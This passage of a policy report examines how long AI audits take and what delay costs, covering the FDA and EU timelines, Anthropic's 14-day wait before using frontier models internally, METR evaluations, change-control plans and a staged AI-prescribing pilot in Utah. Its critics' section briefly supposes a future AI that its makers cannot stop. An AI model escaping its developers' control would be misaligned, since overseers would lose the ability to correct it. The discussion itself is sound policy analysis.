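The US government has its own review window, in which companies can give national security agencies early access to their models, but the agencies cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how long the reviews actually take. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

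Medical regulators have reviewed AI products for longer. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide 95% of these applications within 90 days, not counting the time companies take to answer its questions. Including that time, it aims for an average of 112 days for fiscal years 2025 to 2027. The FDA does not set separate targets for AI devices.

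The FDA took 89 days to authorise IDx-DR, an early AI product that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It received the application on 12 January 2018 and authorised the product on 11 April, using a different procedure meant for new kinds of device. The company had already tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites before applying, so the 89 days don't include most of the time spent gathering evidence.

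In Europe, an approved private organisation called a notified body must check most medical AI software before it goes on sale. In surveys for the European Commission, these bodies have commonly reported taking 13 to 18 months to certify a device. Part of the difference from the US arises because the European figure can include long periods in which the company completes its paperwork.

| Check | Published time | What the figure leaves out |
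|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5 | 4 weeks of access, 3 weeks of work | Any earlier wait for access, and repairs |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 | 8 days of access | Any earlier wait for access, and repairs |
| US clearance of medical devices | Goal of 112 days on average | Trials before the application |
| US authorisation of IDx-DR | 89 days | Trials before the application |
| EU certification of medical devices | Commonly 13 to 18 months | Trials before the application |
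| EU assessment of high-risk AI | None, because the duties have not begun | Everything |

There are no good public figures for how long organisations wait for an algorithm auditor, how often systems fail at each gate or how long repairs take. The gap is widest for ordinary systems such as the benefits tree and the face gate. An organisation can estimate its own delay by recording four dates at each gate: when it asked for the audit, when the auditor started, when the auditor gave a verdict, and when any repaired system passed.

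### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A fixed waiting period makes the delay predictable. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a trial in which the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the commitment verbatim.

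The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. A check at public release would come too late, because a company can use a model internally before selling it.

An audit that finishes within the 14 days adds no further delay to the research, though the commitment does not require one. An auditor who wanted 20 business days would be only halfway through when the 14 days ended. Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough for that audit.

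Anthropic announced the wait together with a separate delay in training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, including work on alignment (making models behave as intended). No particular incident prompted the change. The pause gives the company time to improve its security and its models. It is not an audit either, because Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress.

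Some coverage confused the measures. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) lists the 14-day wait and the training delay separately, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a public release. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but for a different reason. It found that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. That pause resembles a failed stage gate, since the models have to wait until the company repairs the filters.

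The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for every new model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they illustrate why an audit that runs alongside other work delays progress by less than the length of the audit.

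### Delay caused by missing standards

An audit can also start late because nobody has written down what the system must achieve. Without a standard, the developer has to guess which evidence to collect, and the auditor has to draft criteria before testing anything. If a later standard sets different requirements, they have to redo some of the work.

The EU's AI Act shows this on a large scale. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves the technical detail to standards. A developer that follows an approved standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work.

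The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

For some systems, a missing standard also makes the audit longer. Most developers of high-risk AI can assess their own systems, but a developer of software that searches a crowd for particular faces can do this only if it has applied approved standards in full. If those standards don't exist, a notified body has to assess the system. This rule would not apply to the face gate in the running example, because the gate only confirms that a person is the owner of the pass.

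The postponement mostly delays protection, since companies can keep selling and using these systems in the meantime. It spares them from paying for assessments that a later standard might make useless. But an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 cannot rely on the postponed duties. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers change the design significantly. A developer therefore has a reason to release a system shortly before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

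Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing interim criteria with an expiry date. Developers would know what to test, and auditors could gain experience before regulators publish the final standard. Developers would still need to replace some evidence, but test sets and records of data would probably remain useful.

### Late benefits and avoided harm

Delay can harm people even when the developer is a public body with no competitors. Suppose the current benefits tree wrongly refuses 40 eligible households a week, and a new version would cut this to 10. If an audit delays the new version by 3.8 weeks, 114 more eligible households will be wrongly refused.

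The new version might also have a serious fault of its own. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that wrongly refuses another 60 households a week, and without an audit the office would take 26 weeks to notice. The expected harm is

0.2 × 60 × 26 = 312 households

An audit that catches 80% of such faults would prevent about 250 wrongful refusals, over twice as many as the delay causes. If the chance of a fault were 5%, the audit would prevent about 62 wrongful refusals, and the delay, which would then be 3.2 weeks, would cause 96. In that case, the office would do better to release the tree at once and audit it while it is in use. The decision depends on how often new versions are faulty, which organisations seldom know.

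Counting households also treats every wrongful refusal as equally bad and assumes the office would correct the errors equally fast. A fault that harmed mainly disabled applicants could justify a longer delay than the count alone would.

Companies also worry that competitors will overtake them while they wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead to act in line with its mission. A rule that binds every company would remove much of this disadvantage within one country, though foreign competitors could still gain. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose its benefits.

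Some critics think such delays are much too short. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models stand between today's AI and one that its makers can't stop, 14 days per generation would add only 84 days. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. People who expect disaster from rapid development regard delay as good in itself, so the drawbacks of a late release won't persuade them. That argument concerns the most powerful models, so it gives a benefits office no reason to prefer a slow audit to an equally thorough fast one.

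Early checks may also make up for their own delay by shortening later repairs. Kim and colleagues say that problems are typically easier and less costly to fix when assessors find them early, and their pilots suggest the same, but they did not measure the saving. Under the formula, an early gate would save time overall if it reduced later repair time by more than the waiting and review time it added. With the figures used above, an extra early gate that held up development would add 3 weeks before any repairs. Even if it prevented every failure at the other three gates, it would save only 2.4 weeks of expected repairs, so it would be worthwhile only if it ran alongside development or prevented much harm.

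### How audit results age

A slow audit can be out of date when it appears. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the time horizon of AI models at METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so a six-week check spans

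1.4 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.4 of a doubling

By the end of the check, the length of task that the best models can complete could have grown by about 30%. In the year between two annual audits, the same trend would increase it about tenfold.

The estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a six-week check would take between 0.35 and 0.43 of a doubling time. The time horizons themselves were less reliable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

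Practical abilities may not grow as fast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's benchmark with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the time horizon that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. An audit of how well a model does a real job may therefore stay accurate for longer than the benchmark trend suggests.

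METR (2026) recorded its observations from an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. By then it had already released a newer report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on much more inside information. METR gave the date of the earlier observations and referred readers to the newer report, so they could judge how much weight to give the older findings.

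A finding that a particular version of a model gives wrong refund advice 6% of the time remains true of that version while the auditor writes the report. Delay weakens any conclusion that depends on the rest of the world, such as a claim that the model is no more dangerous than others on the market, or that its safeguards can resist the best available attacks. Findings also become outdated when the company changes the system.

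METR's trend doesn't apply to the benefits tree. If nobody edits the tree or changes the benefit rules, last year's test of all 1,024 combinations is still valid. The face gate falls between the tree and the language model, since its error rates can change with the staff, the season's daylight or a dirty camera. An audit's expiry date should therefore depend on the system. A one-year expiry for every audit would waste time on retesting the tree and leave the language model unchecked for too long.

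### Matching tests to risk, starting early and reusing evidence

Suppose the customer-service company changes its language model, instructions or documents 20 times a year. Full audits of every change, at 3.8 weeks each, would take 76 weeks. If only four changes are major enough to need a full audit and the other 16 need a day of automated tests each, the total falls to about 18 working weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for the leading AI companies. At regular intervals, auditors would examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as the system's settings.

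This approach relies on someone to decide which changes are major, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to call everything minor. Government organisations face a similar temptation when they classify their own systems. The framework could list in advance the changes that always need a full audit, such as connecting the model to customers' orders or letting it issue refunds.

Auditors can also start before the system is finished. For example, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. In September 2026 it promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It reached agreements with four assessors in November. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

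An evaluator who already works inside the company doesn't have to negotiate a new contract or wait for documents before every release. This could reduce the time spent waiting and gathering evidence, though nobody has published a measurement of by how much. Early tests can't replace the final check, because the developer may change the model afterwards, as OpenAI did when it repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards. But the final check can be shorter if it mainly covers what has changed since the early tests.

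Several audits can also share evidence. Suppose 50 buildings buy the same face-matching software, and a thorough laboratory test takes two weeks. Testing the software once instead of 50 times would save 98 weeks of work. Each building's auditor would then check the software version and test only the local set-up. But a mistake in the shared test would affect all 50 audits, so the supplier should have a second laboratory repeat part of the test.

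The next auditor can reuse evidence only if they have access to it. In its October assessment, METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. An auditor without METR's access would have to rely on METR's conclusions or start again.

### Changes approved in advance

A developer who often updates a system could save more time by having the auditor approve a plan for future changes. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans, called predetermined change control plans, for medical devices. The FDA published final guidance on them for AI software two years later.

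The plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them and the results each one must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. If it wants to use the device for a new purpose, it generally has to apply again.

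The owner of the face gate could use the same idea. The plan might let the supplier retrain the software on more photographs if the new version wrongly refuses no more than 1.5% of each group's entries in a fresh test. It would not let the supplier start using the software to search for wanted people. With four updates a year, separate audits would take 15.2 weeks in total. If agreeing the plan took two extra weeks and each update then needed a one-week test, the total would be six weeks.

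The plan should set its limits as fixed figures. If it instead allowed each update to be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, a gate that wrongly refused 0.9% of entries could wrongly refuse 1.9% after five updates, even though each update followed the plan.

Advance approval works best when developers can predict their changes, as a supplier of face-recognition software probably can. A supplier of a general-purpose language model may not know which abilities its next round of training will produce, so a plan could cover new filters or documents but would be a poor way to approve a new model. Because the company runs the later tests itself, an auditor should check some of them without warning. Otherwise, the outside audit will gradually become an internal one.

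### Staged release in Utah

Staged release allows some people to use a system before the checks are complete. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the three stages. The last column here shows what an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence if the physicians found no serious errors.

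| Patients | What the physician does | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Only the first 100 patients have to wait for a physician. Everyone after that can get a prescription immediately, while the evidence continues to build. The approach also tests the system on real patients, whose descriptions of their symptoms may be less clear than those in laboratory test cases.

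The later stages provide less protection. From the 101st patient, a physician may find an error only after a patient has started the treatment. Once the weekly samples begin, a rare fault can last for weeks. Suppose the system treats 400 patients a week and makes a serious error with four of them, and a physician checks 20 of the 400. The sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four, so on average the fault would continue for about five weeks before a physician saw it.

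The number of patients may also be the wrong measure of progress. If 500 people sign up in the first week, the pilot could reach its last stage before any slow side effects appear. If a tenth of the patients have dark skin, the first 100 will include about ten of them, and even if all ten prescriptions are correct, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%. A framework for staged release should therefore set a minimum time for each stage and a minimum number of cases from each group, as well as a total number of cases.

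Acne creams suit this method because the physician can usually stop a bad treatment before it does lasting damage. The method doesn't suit a building that stores dangerous chemicals, because someone admitted by mistake could do serious harm before the next weekly sample reveals the error. The benefits office could let the new tree approve payments immediately and recover any overpayments later, but have a caseworker confirm every refusal until the tree has a good record with each group of applicants.
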